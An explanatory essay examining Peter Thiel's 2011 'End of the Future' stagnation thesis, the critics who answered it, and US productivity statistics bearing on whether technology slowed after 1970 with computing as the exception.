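# Peter Thiel's 2011 stagnation thesis and the claim that computing, now AI, is the only technology still advancing

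## What is the stagnation thesis, and where did it come from?

The stagnation thesis is the claim that technology has progressed more slowly since about 1970 than it did in the century or two before. Several economists have put forward versions of it. Perhaps the best-known version outside economics comes from Peter Thiel, a German-born American investor, who set it out in "The End of the Future", an October 2011 essay for the conservative magazine *National Review*. Thiel exempted computers, software and the internet from the slowdown (the computing exception), and argued that computers had become the great technological hope more or less by default. This exception later grew into a bolder claim. By 2025 Thiel was treating artificial intelligence (AI) as the only remaining source of major technological progress (the sole-hope claim).

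### A claim about speed

The thesis allows for a good deal of progress. Thiel wrote in 2011 that innovation in medicine and biotechnology "has not stalled completely", and in Ngo and Nixon's collection of his remarks he describes progress elsewhere as "not as fast as advertised". In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026), he similarly said that progress had slowed since the late 1960s. A new vaccine or a better battery is therefore not a counterexample by itself. To count against Thiel, evidence would have to show that the fields he names improved as fast after 1970 as they had before.

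Thiel is less careful about what he compares the current pace of progress with. His thesis compares the decades since 1970 with the decades before them, but he also measures progress against the "admittedly lofty hopes of the 1950s and 1960s". A field can fall short of those hopes without having slowed, if the forecasters were wrong. Travel speed fails both tests, since ships, railways, cars and aircraft got faster for centuries and then the supersonic airliner Concorde left service in 2003 with no successor. Underwater cities, another of his examples, fail only the second test, because nobody was building them and so there was no progress to slow.

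Thiel also sees a sign of stagnation in how the meaning of "technology" has narrowed. He told The Harvard Salient that in 2026 the word usually means computers, whereas in 1967 it would also have meant rockets, supersonic aircraft, new medicines and the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops and the farming methods that went with them. He thinks the meaning narrowed because fewer fields were making progress. But words narrow for many reasons, so this example proves little.

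Thiel's shorthand for the divide is bits and atoms. Bits are information technology, such as search engines, and atoms are physical technology (energy, transport, medicine, farming), such as nuclear reactors or new drugs. In a 2015 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, he spoke of "stagnation in the world of atoms, not bits". Some technologies, such as self-driving cars, involve both.

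The usual example of progress in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, the count grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, for example from one million to one billion.

Technological progress is harder to measure across the whole economy. Economists usually use growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output growth that remains after they subtract growth in labour and capital. If a bakery makes 2 per cent more bread than last year with the same bakers, hours and ovens, its TFP has risen by 2 per cent. The bakers may have found a better process, or the manager may have drawn up a better rota. TFP is only an indirect measure of technology because it doesn't separate these causes from each other or from errors in measuring the bread, hours or ovens.

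Research productivity is a separate measure, defined as a field's rate of improvement divided by the research effort spent on it. Thiel gave The Harvard Salient a rough example. He said universities produce around 100 times as many PhDs today as in the 1920s, so even if science advances as fast now as it did then, the average scientist is 99 per cent less productive. The arithmetic is right, but it does not establish that progress has slowed, and Thiel does not quite claim that it does. Research productivity can fall sharply while progress holds steady, as long as somebody keeps paying for more researchers.

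### A pessimist whom computing had made rich

The thesis drew attention partly because of its author. Thiel studied philosophy and law at Stanford and co-founded the online payments company PayPal, which eBay bought in 2002 for $1.5 billion; his share was $55 million. In 2004 he made the first outside investment in Facebook, putting in $500,000. By 2011 that stake was worth at least $1.5 billion, according to George Packer's *New Yorker* profile *No Death, No Taxes*. Thiel also co-founded the venture-capital firm Founders Fund and Palantir, whose software finds patterns in large amounts of data for government agencies.

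Packer's profile opens with Thiel in a Palo Alto café, holding up an iPhone and declining to call it a breakthrough. "Compare this with the Apollo space program," he said. He thought the internet was "a net plus, but not a big one". He expected Twitter to give five hundred people job security for a decade, but doubted it would do much for American living standards.

The historian Niall Ferguson explained the appeal of Thiel's argument in a 2012 Newsweek column, *The Pessimistic Billionaire*. A listener has reason to discount the claim that technology will save everyone when it comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, but Thiel was saying something closer to the opposite. That is a fair reason to hear him out, though it isn't evidence that he was right, and his interests were more mixed than the column suggests. His firm, Founders Fund, had invested in the rocket company SpaceX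 and several biotechnology start-ups, so it had an interest in spreading the belief that everyone else had neglected rockets and biology.

### The year 2011

The essay came out three years after the financial crisis, which had hurt Thiel badly. His hedge fund, Clarium, held more than $7 billion in the summer of 2008 and about $350 million in 2011, most of it by then his own. Packer writes that Thiel developed his theory of a "tech slowdown" as his fortune declined, and a sceptic could dismiss the theory as a reaction to those losses. But Thiel argued that stagnation had caused the crisis. In an interview that Econlib (2011) discussed that January, he said the whole boom and bust had happened "because there was not enough technological innovation". On this view, people had borrowed in expectation of growth that never came.

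Cowen reached a similar diagnosis in the same month. His short e-book *The Great Stagnation* blamed the crisis on Americans thinking they were richer than they were. Cowen argued that the United States had grown fast by picking "low-hanging fruit": free land, a burst of invention between about 1880 and 1940, and the large returns from schooling bright children who would earlier have gone without. Most of that fruit was gone, and median incomes had grown much more slowly since 1973. He granted that the internet was wonderful for the curious but thought it had done little for material living standards. The two men influenced each other, and Thiel told the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2012), in *A Conversation with Peter Thiel*, that Cowen had dedicated the book to him.

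Robert Gordon, an economist who asked in a 2012 paper whether American growth was over, also stressed gains that a country can make only once, such as bringing more people into work and keeping them in school longer. Cowen and Gordon mostly explain the slowdown by what was left to discover or exploit, though Cowen is more hopeful that it will end. Thiel puts more weight on culture and regulation, which people could in principle change. Comment's *Hope in the Valley* reports that he describes his disagreement with Cowen as nature against culture.

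The slogan of the thesis comes from a third text of that year, a manifesto that Founders Fund posted on its website. Packer quotes its complaint: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." (A Twitter post could then run to 140 characters.) Virani (2013), in *Peter Thiel vs the science fiction masters*, names the manifesto's author as Bruce Gibney, a partner at the firm, and Ngo and Nixon also note that Thiel was not its main writer. Still, people generally credit the line to Thiel, who has repeated it often.

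Founders Fund's manifesto, *What happened to the future?*, is more about investing than history. According to the firm, venture capital did very well from the 1960s to the 1990s, when it backed risky technologies such as semiconductors and early biotechnology. From 1999 its average returns were negative, which the firm blames on a turn towards "features, widgets, irrelevances". The firm describes computers and communications as "major exceptions" to a general disappointment. In other fields, technologies that had once seemed futuristic still did. Putting a kilogram into orbit, for example, still cost about $19,000, a price that had hardly moved since the 1960s. Even in computing, the firm found it hard to detect the effect of ever-faster processors in the productivity statistics.

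The manifesto differs somewhat from Thiel on the causes of stagnation. It argues that some technologies lagged partly because they never received the sustained funding that electronics did, and that investors can fix this. A user named clay shared the text on the forum Hacker News that July (clay, 2011, *What Happened to the Future?*). An entrepreneur whom sixty venture firms had turned down counted 22 consumer internet companies in the Founders Fund portfolio and called the firm part of the problem. Another commenter replied with a list of the firm's riskier investments, including SpaceX.

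Thiel's essay followed on 3 October. It opens with a passage from the Book of Revelation about a black horse and the price of wheat. The Stanford Review, the student newspaper Thiel had founded, told readers in *Is it the End of the Future?* that he was not advocating some sort of Rapture.

### Thiel before the thesis

Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014) traces the thesis to essays, talks and debates from about 2008, but Thiel's main essay of that year, "The Optimistic Thought Experiment", is mostly about globalisation. According to its subtitle, there are no good long-run bets against globalisation, roughly because an investor who bet on its collapse would have no functioning world in which to collect. Theopolis Institute's *Global Boom and Bust* (2018) summarises his view of speculative bubbles, which is that they inflate when people expect much of globalisation and burst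 when it brings less. In the extracts that open Foresight Institute's *Peter Thiel on technology and globalization*, he describes the good outcome as a narrow path between worldwide anarchy and worldwide tyranny. At this stage he did not seem to think technology had slowed. In Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview from a conference on smarter-than-human machines, he described several technologies as "accelerating very quickly", including biotechnology, which by 2011 he listed among the disappointments. But there were hints of the later view. He complained to Reason that government interference was holding back research on ageing, and he told *Wired*, in a remark quoted in Biostasis' *Peter Thiel*, that the acceleration from horses to rockets to the internet would not continue automatically. The thesis took shape after the crash. In 2009 he wrote of a "deadly race between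 politics and technology", and Packer reports that he came to fear globalisation would end in conflict unless a new technological revolution arrived.

### What happened, why, and what to do

When Cowen asked him in 2015 how the stagnation would end, Thiel first separated three questions: whether there has been stagnation, what caused it, and what would get us out. When the news site CNET pressed him on why energy had lagged behind chips, he said that this was the question he had "tried to avoid". He kept the questions apart for a tactical reason, which National Review's *Peter Thiel and the Why-Things-Have-Slowed-Down Question* highlighted. Once people start discussing causes, he argued, the right blames environmentalism, the left blames Ronald Reagan and financial engineering, and they never agree that there is a problem.

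He has not kept to this strictly. He told Ferguson in 2012 that "everything else is being regulated to death," and regulation was also the first cause he offered Cowen. The remedy he suggested to Cowen was modest. He did not expect much from lobbying Washington and preferred to help particular companies succeed "at the margins", hoping that a few visible successes would draw talented people back into fields they had abandoned.

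Whether there has been a slowdown should be the easiest of the three to settle, but Thiel has been evasive about what would settle it. When Cowen asked him for one number that would show the stagnation was over, Thiel rejected the premise, saying that the future depends on what people choose to do and isn't something to sit and watch for. In 2026 he told The Harvard Salient that people may measure progress however they like, by plane speeds, cancer cures or income per head, as long as they measure it. The second answer is better because, if the thesis is about speed, some set of measurements should be able to show the slowdown ending, regardless of who ends it.

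It is also easier to accept some of these answers and reject others than Thiel's critics or admirers tend to assume. A reader can agree that progress slowed and still think, with Cowen, that the easy discoveries ran out, in which case loosening the rules on reactors and drugs would help less than Thiel expects. Another reader might agree with Thiel that regulation caused much of the slowdown and still judge that some of those rules were worth the lost progress.

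## How does the 2011 essay argue its case?

Thiel's October 2011 essay is mostly about whether technology has slowed, though he repeatedly comments on causes and ends by asking what the government could do. *National Review* put the essay on its cover, according to *The Future and Its Enemies*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of *Zero to One*, the book in which Thiel later expanded on the essay.

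Thiel argues that nobody can judge the state of science directly, so he looks at results that anyone can see. In his view, those results have disappointed since about 1970 in transport, energy, farming and medicine, while computers kept improving. He argues that computers can't have made up for the rest, because American wages have barely grown since 1973. He thinks the same disappointment lay behind the financial crisis and now threatens democratic politics. Some of these steps rest on evidence and others on inference, and the closing pages are largely rhetoric.

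### Why Thiel looks for indirect evidence

In the opening paragraphs, which Hot Air's *Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Mars as the New Frontier* (2025) quotes at length, Thiel says that liberals tend to call science and technology healthy and conservatives sometimes call them false utopias, but that both assume they are advancing fast. He replies that progress "is neither automatic nor mechanistic; it is rare". He argues that most people in history lived in poverty that hardly changed from one generation to the next, and that no law says the West's exceptional rise must continue. This is a sensible inference from history, and it makes a slowdown less surprising. But it doesn't show whether one has happened, because it gives no more reason to expect the rise to end in 1970 than in 1870 or 2070.

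Thiel then asks who could judge the rate of progress across so many fields. Each takes half a lifetime to master, he argues, so nobody can properly compare and weigh progress in nanotechnology, cryptography, superstring theory "and 610 other disciplines". Specialists know their own fields, but he has come to suspect that "in almost all fields" they are really politicians in disguise. He acknowledges this measurement problem and promises to return to it, but continues with his argument.

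Thiel's point about specialisation is reasonable, but his suspicion of scientists is rhetoric, since he gives no example of a field whose members have exaggerated their progress. When beisny (2011) shared the essay on the forum MetaFilter, in a post titled *a desert, and not in an enchanted forest*, one reader replied that blanket accusations against scientists would hardly help science advance.

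If nobody can measure progress across six hundred fields, Thiel can't either, so the measurement problem is as awkward for pessimists as for optimists. He tries to get around it by assuming, without saying so, that results outsiders can see, such as speeds, prices and lifespans, track progress in the science behind them. He also has to pick a handful of fields, and he never explains how he picked them.

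### The fields he surveys

The table sets out the main evidence, drawn from the extracts in Ngo and Nixon, beside the yardstick Thiel uses for each item.

| Field | What Thiel cites | What he compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Concorde's retirement in 2003 | Speeds that had risen since the sixteenth century |
| Oil | Real prices in 2011 | The price spike of 1979–80, which 2011 exceeded |
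| Energy policy | Obama's 2011 call for one-third oil independence by 2020 | Nixon's 1974 call for full energy independence by 1980 |
| Nuclear power | An industry in retreat even before the 2011 Fukushima accident | A 1954 promise of electricity "too cheap to meter" |
| Grain | Yields up 47 per cent since 1980 | Yields up 126 per cent from 1950 to 1980 |
| Cancer | No victory after four decades | A 1970 promise of victory within six years |
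| Life expectancy of American men | A gain of 3.8 years from 1990 to 2010 | A gain of 4.7 years from 1970 to 1990 |
| New drugs | "Far fewer" blockbusters in the pipeline | No figure |

The right-hand column matters because the stagnation thesis is a claim about speed. Only the travel and grain rows compare recent decades with the pace before 1970, and the grain figures put the break at 1980. The rows on energy policy, nuclear power and cancer only compare results with promises. Both periods in the life expectancy row come after 1970. The gain shrank by about a fifth between them, but without an earlier figure, this doesn't show whether progress slowed around 1970. Thiel is fairly careful here, calling life expectancy a cruder measure and claiming only "some deceleration".

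Thiel's grain figures are the easiest to check. Lester Brown (2005), in *Raising the Earth's Productivity*, reports that the world's annual grain harvest rose by 113 per cent, from 630 million tons in 1950 to 1,340 million in 1976. Brown later reported in the environmental magazine Grist that yield, the harvest per hectare, tripled from 1.1 tons in 1950 to 3.3 tons in 2011, growing by 2.2 per cent a year until 1990 and 1.3 per cent a year after that. At 2.2 per cent a year, yields would have risen by about 92 per cent by 1980, well short of Thiel's 126 per cent. So unless yields grew unusually fast before 1980, Thiel probably took the total harvest, which also grows when farmers plant more land, and called it yield. Brown's figures still show yield growth slowing, but less sharply than Thiel's, which imply a fall from about 2.8 per cent a year to 1.3 per cent.

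Energy gets the most space, because Thiel thinks it explains part of the trouble in transport. People usually blame slower travel on the cost of fuel, and he takes expensive fuel as a sign that energy technology has failed. Clean energy has become what he calls "energy too expensive to afford", and he warns that the real alternative to oil may be dirtier coal. This assumes that the price of oil measures the state of energy technology, but the price also rises when demand grows or producers hold back supply. Thiel could fairly answer that with good enough technology nobody would care much about the price of oil, but that makes the price a rather loose measure of how fast technology is advancing.

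Thiel supports the point with the example of Warren Buffett, whose company had invested $44 billion in BNSF Railway, most of it in late 2009. Buffett called the investment a wager on America's economic future. Thiel observes that coal makes up 40 per cent of rail freight, and that railways will do especially well if travel and energy return to past patterns. The example is neat rhetoric but weak evidence, because Buffett can make money from coal trains without believing anything about the next century.

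*Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*, by the writer Dan Wang, excerpts a talk in which Thiel used a better version of the commodity argument. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that a basket of commodities would get cheaper over the next decade, and Simon won. People took the result as a sign that human ingenuity was outpacing scarcity. Thiel says that if the two had repeated the bet over every ten-year period, Ehrlich would have been winning since 1994. Price increases across a whole basket are harder to explain away than an increase in oil alone, though strong demand can push up many prices at once.

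In the passage on medicine, Thiel moves from evidence to causes. He expects fewer big drugs and gives three possible reasons, each with a "perhaps": an obstructive FDA (the American drug regulator), feckless biologists, and the complexity of human biology. Large drug companies were about to lose roughly a third of their revenue to expiring patents, and they had responded by closing research departments that had produced little. MetaFilter readers offered counterexamples. One pointed to Gleevec, a drug that had turned some fatal leukaemias into a chronic illness. Another said the cost of DNA sequencing was falling tenfold every year, much faster than Moore's law. Gleevec is the better reply, because sequencing is a research tool and Thiel's claim was about treatments. But one very good drug doesn't rule out a slowdown either, and neither side in the thread gave a count of new treatments before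 and after 1970.

### Computers, by default

After this survey, Thiel writes the sentence that matters most for the later argument about AI: "By default, computers have become the single great hope for the technological future." People who remember the "single great hope" tend to forget "by default," which means that computers hold this position because other technologies have stalled.

Thiel presents evidence that computing has advanced, in a passage that the blogger Malcolm Pollack (2011) reproduces in *Whither Hence?*. He says that Moore's law had held for much longer than anyone expected in 1965, and that a mobile phone in 2011 had more computing power than the whole Apollo programme had in 1969. He adds that thousands of internet start-ups launched each year, and that between two and six of them might be worth more than a billion dollars within five years. Led by Google, companies had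 nearly doubled the pay of the best engineers in three years, and Facebook had 750 million users.

Thiel presents these figures with some skepticism, "from the perspective of Palo Alto", where a return to "the party year of 1999" seemed almost within reach. The dot-com crash began in 2000, and later in the essay he treats the 1990s boom as a bet on growth that did not come. Valuations are also a poor guide to technological progress, because a company can become valuable by taking customers from a competitor that did the job nearly as well.

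Thiel makes roughly this point himself. He wonders whether supercomputers will create new kinds of economic value or serve as "powerful weapons for reshuffling existing structures", and then asks how anyone can "measure the difference between progress and mere change". He doesn't answer directly in the essay. Ngo and Nixon include an example he gave the journalist Ezra Klein in 2014. He said that email has greatly changed how people communicate but takes up so much time that it has made them only moderately more productive.

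Thiel was harsher about computing in his talks. In a debate with the investor Marc Andreessen, he said people used phones with computing power comparable to the Apollo program's to throw "angry birds at pigs". In another part of Wang's collection, he points out that employment in the computer industry doubled in the 1990s but grew only 17 per cent after 2000, and he calls firms such as Dell and IBM a "Computer Rust Belt". So he exempted computing only in part, because chips kept getting faster but the industry around them already showed some of the symptoms he saw elsewhere. According to Fortune, he also complained that advances in computing had masked disappointments in other fields.

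Two MetaFilter readers argued about the same question. One listed what a 2011 phone could do that a mid-1990s desktop computer could not, including wireless downloads a hundred times faster than an old modem's, satellite navigation, and maps of a whole country. The other replied that all of these technologies had existed ten years earlier, so they were "merely better" and nothing was new. They agreed on the facts but disagreed about what counts as progress. The stagnation thesis is about speed, so the first reader seems right that rapid improvement should count, even when the technology isn't new. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) similarly argues that small and recombined advances often add up to a transformation, and that Thiel misses this because he has a romantic picture of progress.

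Thiel has a reply available, which is that a transformation ought to make people richer.

### From wages to technology

Thiel's answer to the problem of measuring progress is to look at wages, and the essay relies mostly on this argument. He reasons that scientific and technological progress should normally bring greater prosperity, so if prosperity has hardly grown, perhaps technology has hardly progressed. He says American wages and incomes have been broadly stagnant since 1973. He was still using this reasoning in 2026, when he told The Harvard Salient that it was a "basic, Econ 10 intuition" that fast technological progress should trickle into productivity and incomes, though he granted that measurement was extremely difficult.

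The logic is sound, and Thiel puts it cautiously. He concedes that "other factors" may offset the benefits of progress, and claims only that economic numbers contain indirect clues. How reliable these clues are depends on how large those other factors were. Wages could stagnate despite rapid technological progress if the gains went mostly to shareholders or the best-paid workers, or if official statistics did not capture improvements in products.

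Thiel notes that median income (that of the person in the middle) rose by only 10 per cent after 1973, while mean income, which also reflects the gains of the rich, rose by 29 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent a year. Health insurance and other benefits added another 0.2 per cent a year. Corporate profits grew from 9 to 12 per cent of GDP, a shift he thinks "easily exaggerated". He allows that economic gains may lag behind inventions, but 38 years is a long lag. The mean is the more relevant figure here because the gap between it and the median mostly reflects who received the gains, rather than how large they were. By that measure, incomes still grew, but slowly.

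Thiel turns to inflation to get from slow growth to none. He calculates that if the government understated inflation by 0.9 percentage points a year, mean pay and benefits did not grow. The arithmetic is correct, but he supports the premise mostly with a "widely held view" about government figures, adding that a reader who shares it may prefer to go by the price of gold. An error of the same size in the other direction would mean that pay and benefits had grown by 1.8 per cent a year, so this step does little to show that growth has stopped.

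He also says that incomes grew much faster in the four decades before 1973. In a talk that Wang quotes, he said that average incomes rose by 350 per cent after inflation from 1932 to 1972, and by 22 per cent over the next forty years. In a 2012 debate with Google's Eric Schmidt, he said that wages in the earlier period had risen by a factor of six, which is much more than the factor of 4.5 implied by a 350 per cent rise. Both versions also start in 1932, during the Great Depression, which makes the growth that followed look faster than it would from almost any other year.

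Thiel's boldest claim in this section is that, "to a first approximation", progress in computers and failure in energy have roughly cancelled each other out. He compares Americans to Alice in the Red Queen's race, who has to run faster and faster to stay in the same place. To check this claim, a reader would need to know how much computers had added to incomes and how much expensive energy had taken away, but Thiel estimates neither.

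The claim that computers made up for nearly forty years of failure in energy is also hard to reconcile with Thiel's doubts about computing. To make up for that failure, computers must have created a great deal of wealth, and "mere change" could hardly have done so. Thiel never says which view he holds, though the answer matters to anyone who hopes that computers will rescue the rest of the economy.

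The libertarian magazine Reason thought the essay's numbers needed support, so its article *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* used total factor productivity instead. It reported American growth rates of 1.9 per cent a year in the 1960s, 0.9 in the 1970s, 1.1 in the 1980s, 1.3 in the 1990s and 0.7 in the 2000s. These figures suit Thiel's argument better than wages do, because they don't depend on how firms and workers share the gains. They also show a partial recovery in the 1980s and 1990s, which the phrase "since 1973" obscures.

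### Borrowing against the future

In the interview that Econlib discussed that January, Thiel had already blamed the financial crisis on disappointing technology. The essay's explanation is that credit, like technology, depends on expectations about the future. Someone who promises to pay a dollar on Tuesday for a hamburger today has to earn the dollar by Tuesday, and a credit crisis happens when too many people fail to earn what they expected.

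Thiel argues that slow progress makes borrowing both more tempting and more dangerous. Pension funds and other investors no longer get the returns they counted on from ordinary investments, so they borrow to magnify their gains. If an investor buys a $100,000 house with $20,000 of her own money, a 10 per cent rise in the price earns her 50 per cent on that money, before interest, while a 10 per cent fall loses her half of it. In a fast-growing economy she could wait for rising incomes to lift the price again, but in a stagnant one waiting doesn't help.

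Thiel uses this to explain why the technology bubble came before the property bubble. Investors bet on technology in the 1990s. When the growth did not come, they tried to get the same double-digit returns by borrowing heavily against property, which looked safe. He blames both bubbles on one mistake, an almost universal belief in easy progress. He concludes, "Leverage is not a substitute for scientific progress." Pollack thought this was a good point, but found the essay a little too gloomy.

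This explanation may be partly true, but it assumes the slowdown and so adds no evidence for one. In a later conversation with Eric Weinstein, which Ngo and Nixon excerpt, Thiel called the 1930s a healthy decade for invention, when aviation, plastics and household appliances were all getting started, and blamed the Depression on financial mismanagement. If he is right, a crash can happen while technology is advancing quickly, so the 2008 crash is very weak evidence about the state of technology before it.

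In January, a reader at Econlib had also suggested that cheap credit may have caused some of the excessive hopes for technology, because venture funds had a lot of money and had to put it somewhere. The same reader guessed that more realistic investors would have moved their money from start-ups into property, making the housing bubble worse.

### Politics, big projects and Woodstock

The last part of the essay argues that stagnation harms democratic politics. Thiel says democracies work by compromises that let most people win most of the time, and that these compromises depend on growth. Without growth, he argues, there will be "a loser for every winner", and many people will suspect that the winners are running some sort of racket. This inference is plausible, but it assumes no growth, while his own figures show slow growth. Mean incomes in the United States had risen by 29 per cent since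 1973, which left room for many compromises that benefited both sides.

To show how much earlier generations had expected, Thiel cites *The American Challenge*, a 1967 bestseller by the French writer Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber. It forecast that within thirty years Americans would work four seven-hour days a week for 39 weeks a year. Thiel asks readers not to laugh, because he wants to know how a whole consensus could have been so wrong. One possible answer is that people in 1967 were bad at forecasting, which would explain the error even if technology had not slowed down.

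Thiel then asks whether the government could restart innovation. "The state can successfully push science; there is no sense denying it," he writes, citing the Manhattan Project (which built the atomic bomb) and Apollo. He adds that free markets may fund too little basic research. Reason magazine quoted this and replied only, "Wow." Its readers would not have expected a well-known libertarian like Thiel to concede so much.

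Thiel doubts that present-day governments could do this in practice, since few politicians are engineers or scientists or listen to them. He knows of no leader who would cut health spending to pay for biotechnology research, and he says a letter from Einstein would now "get lost in the White House mail room".

Thiel's line about Einstein is a joke, but the history behind it does not support the contrast he draws. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, got an appointment and read him Einstein's 1939 letter about the atomic bomb, which never went through the mail. The White House then handed the matter to a committee that did very little, and work sped up only after British scientists had independently concluded that a bomb was practical. Thiel compares Roosevelt's government at its best, when it ran the Manhattan Project, with the ordinary habits of a modern administration.

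The rest of the essay is mostly rhetoric. Thiel complains that voters prefer Victorian houses and that science fiction "has collapsed as a literary genre", though writers such as Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow had plenty of readers in 2011. The moon landing and the Woodstock festival took place within a few weeks of each other in 1969, and he decides with hindsight that this was "when the hippies took over the country" and the real cultural war over progress was lost. He offers no evidence that the hippies slowed any particular technology. He also suspects that later fights over identity politics are the main reason nobody noticed the slowdown.

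This passage lost Thiel readers. He had worried that discussing causes would divide the left and the right, and the MetaFilter thread suggests he was correct. Its members discussed the hippies at length and said very little about grain yields. One recommended Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* instead, because Cowen at least didn't blame hippies.

Lisa Wallace, a student editor at The Stanford Review, thought the essay contradicted itself by arguing both that the culture wars distract people from technology and that they would be fiercer if people lost their faith in progress. But her quotation leaves out part of the sentence. Thiel wrote that without science and technology, the arguments that Western culture is decaying would "gather far more force". He could believe that and still think the culture wars are a distraction.

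The essay closes with an image of people lost in a desert who believe they are in an enchanted forest. In the version Wang quotes, they have been there for forty years, and the first step towards getting out is to recognize that they are in a desert.

### A plateau, or other countries catching up

Pollack's main objection, published the same day as the essay, doesn't dispute most of Thiel's facts. He expected progress to come in steps. A basic innovation, such as the discovery of oil that led to the internal combustion engine, is like a lifeless region suddenly becoming habitable. Newcomers rush in and fill every niche, then growth levels off until another region opens up. On this view, the world in 2011 was on a plateau. Nobody could say how long it would last, because such innovations are almost impossible to predict. Very few people, for example, had foreseen what the personal computer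 or the internet would do to the economy.

Pollack's picture fits Thiel's evidence fairly well. If computing is the newest territory and cars and aircraft are old ones, we should expect one fast field among slow ones, and we don't need to blame the 1960s counterculture for the slowdown. The picture fits less well with the decades before 1970, when aviation, medicine and farming were all advancing quickly. Pollack doesn't explain why several territories opened together then and only one has since. The idea is also hard to test, because it is as consistent with a plateau of a hundred years as with one of forty.

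To show that pessimists get these things wrong, he quotes physicists who believed their subject was nearly complete. In 1894, for example, about a decade before Einstein published the theory of relativity, Albert Michelson declared that scientists had already found the most important physical laws. This would be a good reply to someone who thought nothing was left to discover, but Thiel thinks plenty is left and complains that people have stopped looking.

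The essay is almost entirely about the West. Wallace, in The Stanford Review, raised the possibility, without quite endorsing it, that Western progress looked slower than it was because poorer countries were catching up quickly. This doesn't explain the slowdown in most of Thiel's fields, because a new factory in China doesn't slow airliners or delay cancer drugs. But it has some force against the wage argument, because foreign competition could hold down American pay even if technology were advancing quickly. Thiel lists globalisation among the "secondary issues" that he thinks leave his conclusion intact. He says it raised living standards partly through cheaper labour, but doesn't consider that cheaper labour could also have held down the wages he was using to measure technology.

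## Did progress slow after about 1970, and was computing the exception?

The TFP figures that Reason used test Thiel's thesis better than wages do, and they mostly support him on the slowdown. American productivity has grown more slowly since about 1970 than in the half-century before, apart from a decade of faster growth that began in the mid-1990s. His claim that computing was the exception has weaker support. Computing has contributed much more to growth than its size would suggest, but since 2007 more than half of TFP growth has come from other industries, and American computer manufacturing has also slowed sharply.

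### Taking away labour and capital

Economists estimate TFP by a method they call growth accounting, which gives each input a weight before subtracting it:

*TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)*

Each input is weighted by its share of total costs. If labour accounts for five-eighths of costs, a 1 per cent increase in labour should raise output by about five-eighths of 1 per cent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), American businesses outside farming used 2.7 per cent more capital and 1.1 per cent more labour in 2025 than in 2024. Combined input rose by 1.7 per cent, which implies weights of about three-eighths for capital and five-eighths for labour. Output rose by 2.6 per cent, which is 0.9 percentage points more than input using these rounded figures. The bureau's own estimate of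 TFP growth is 0.8 per cent.

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It is easier to measure than TFP, but it rises whenever workers get more equipment, even if the equipment is no better than before. It also rises when the workforce becomes more skilled on average. This happened in 2020, when businesses mostly shed younger and less educated workers, and the bureau's index of labour composition rose by 2.8 per cent. TFP allows for both effects, so it comes closer to measuring technology.

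The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that TFP is a remainder, which also includes gains from larger scale and from workers moving to better firms. The briefing puts the contribution of research and development at between 0.08 and 0.38 per cent a year from 1988 to 2023, when TFP grew by roughly 0.9 per cent a year. Research is not the only source of new technology, but a good part of TFP growth probably doesn't come from new technology at all.

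Single years are especially unreliable. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, TFP rose by 3.9 per cent in 2021 and fell by 1.1 per cent in 2022. The remainder had picked up the economy's uneven recovery from the pandemic, not a loss of technical knowledge. Comparisons over a decade or more are much safer.

### Two slowdowns and a boom

Robert Gordon makes the longest comparison, in his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. The Roots of Progress essay *Technological stagnation*, by a onetime sceptic of the thesis, cites his figures. Output per hour grew by 2.82 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62 per cent a year from 1970 to 2014. Total factor productivity grew by 1.89 per cent a year in the first period and by less than 1 per cent a year in every decade since. Gordon's starting point of 1920 is fairer than 1932, which Thiel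 used in his talks, because it includes the fall into the Depression as well as the recovery.

If output per hour had kept growing at its earlier rate, which was 1.2 percentage points a year higher, an hour's work in 2014 would have produced about two-thirds more than it did.

The size of the slowdown depends on where the record is divided. When the Congressional Research Service splits it at 2000, labour productivity growth barely slows, from 2.2 per cent a year in 1950–1999 to 2.0 per cent in 2000–2024, though TFP growth falls from 1.4 to 0.9 per cent. But the first period includes the 1970s and 1980s, which were slow. With those decades and the 1990s removed, the averages imply annual growth of about 2.7 per cent in labour productivity and 2.2 per cent in TFP for the 1950s and 1960s. These estimates are rough because they are calculated from rounded numbers, but they place the break about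 where Thiel does.

| Period | Labour productivity, % a year | TFP, % a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–70 | 2.8 | 1.9 | Gordon, in The Roots of Progress |
| 1970–89 | 1.7 | 0.8 | Congressional Research Service |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.3 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.6 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

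Total factor productivity grew much faster in the late 1990s than in the early 1990s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions of manufacturing industries to private nonfarm business multifactor productivity* (2018) puts growth at 0.44 per cent a year from 1990 to 1995 and 1.29 per cent from 1995 to 2000. Productivity growth had slowed before this speed-up and slowed again after it, and economists usually date the three changes to 1973, 1995 and 2004. The speed-up after 1995 is the best evidence that computers helped the economy, so it is odd that Thiel passes over it.

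Some economists think the boom was the anomaly, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing. They argue that productivity jumped when firms reorganised around computers, and that growth then returned to the pace of the 1970s and 1980s. The briefing also reports an International Monetary Fund finding that slower TFP growth accounts for more than half of the decline in world economic growth this century. If the slowdown is that widespread, purely American causes can't fully explain it.

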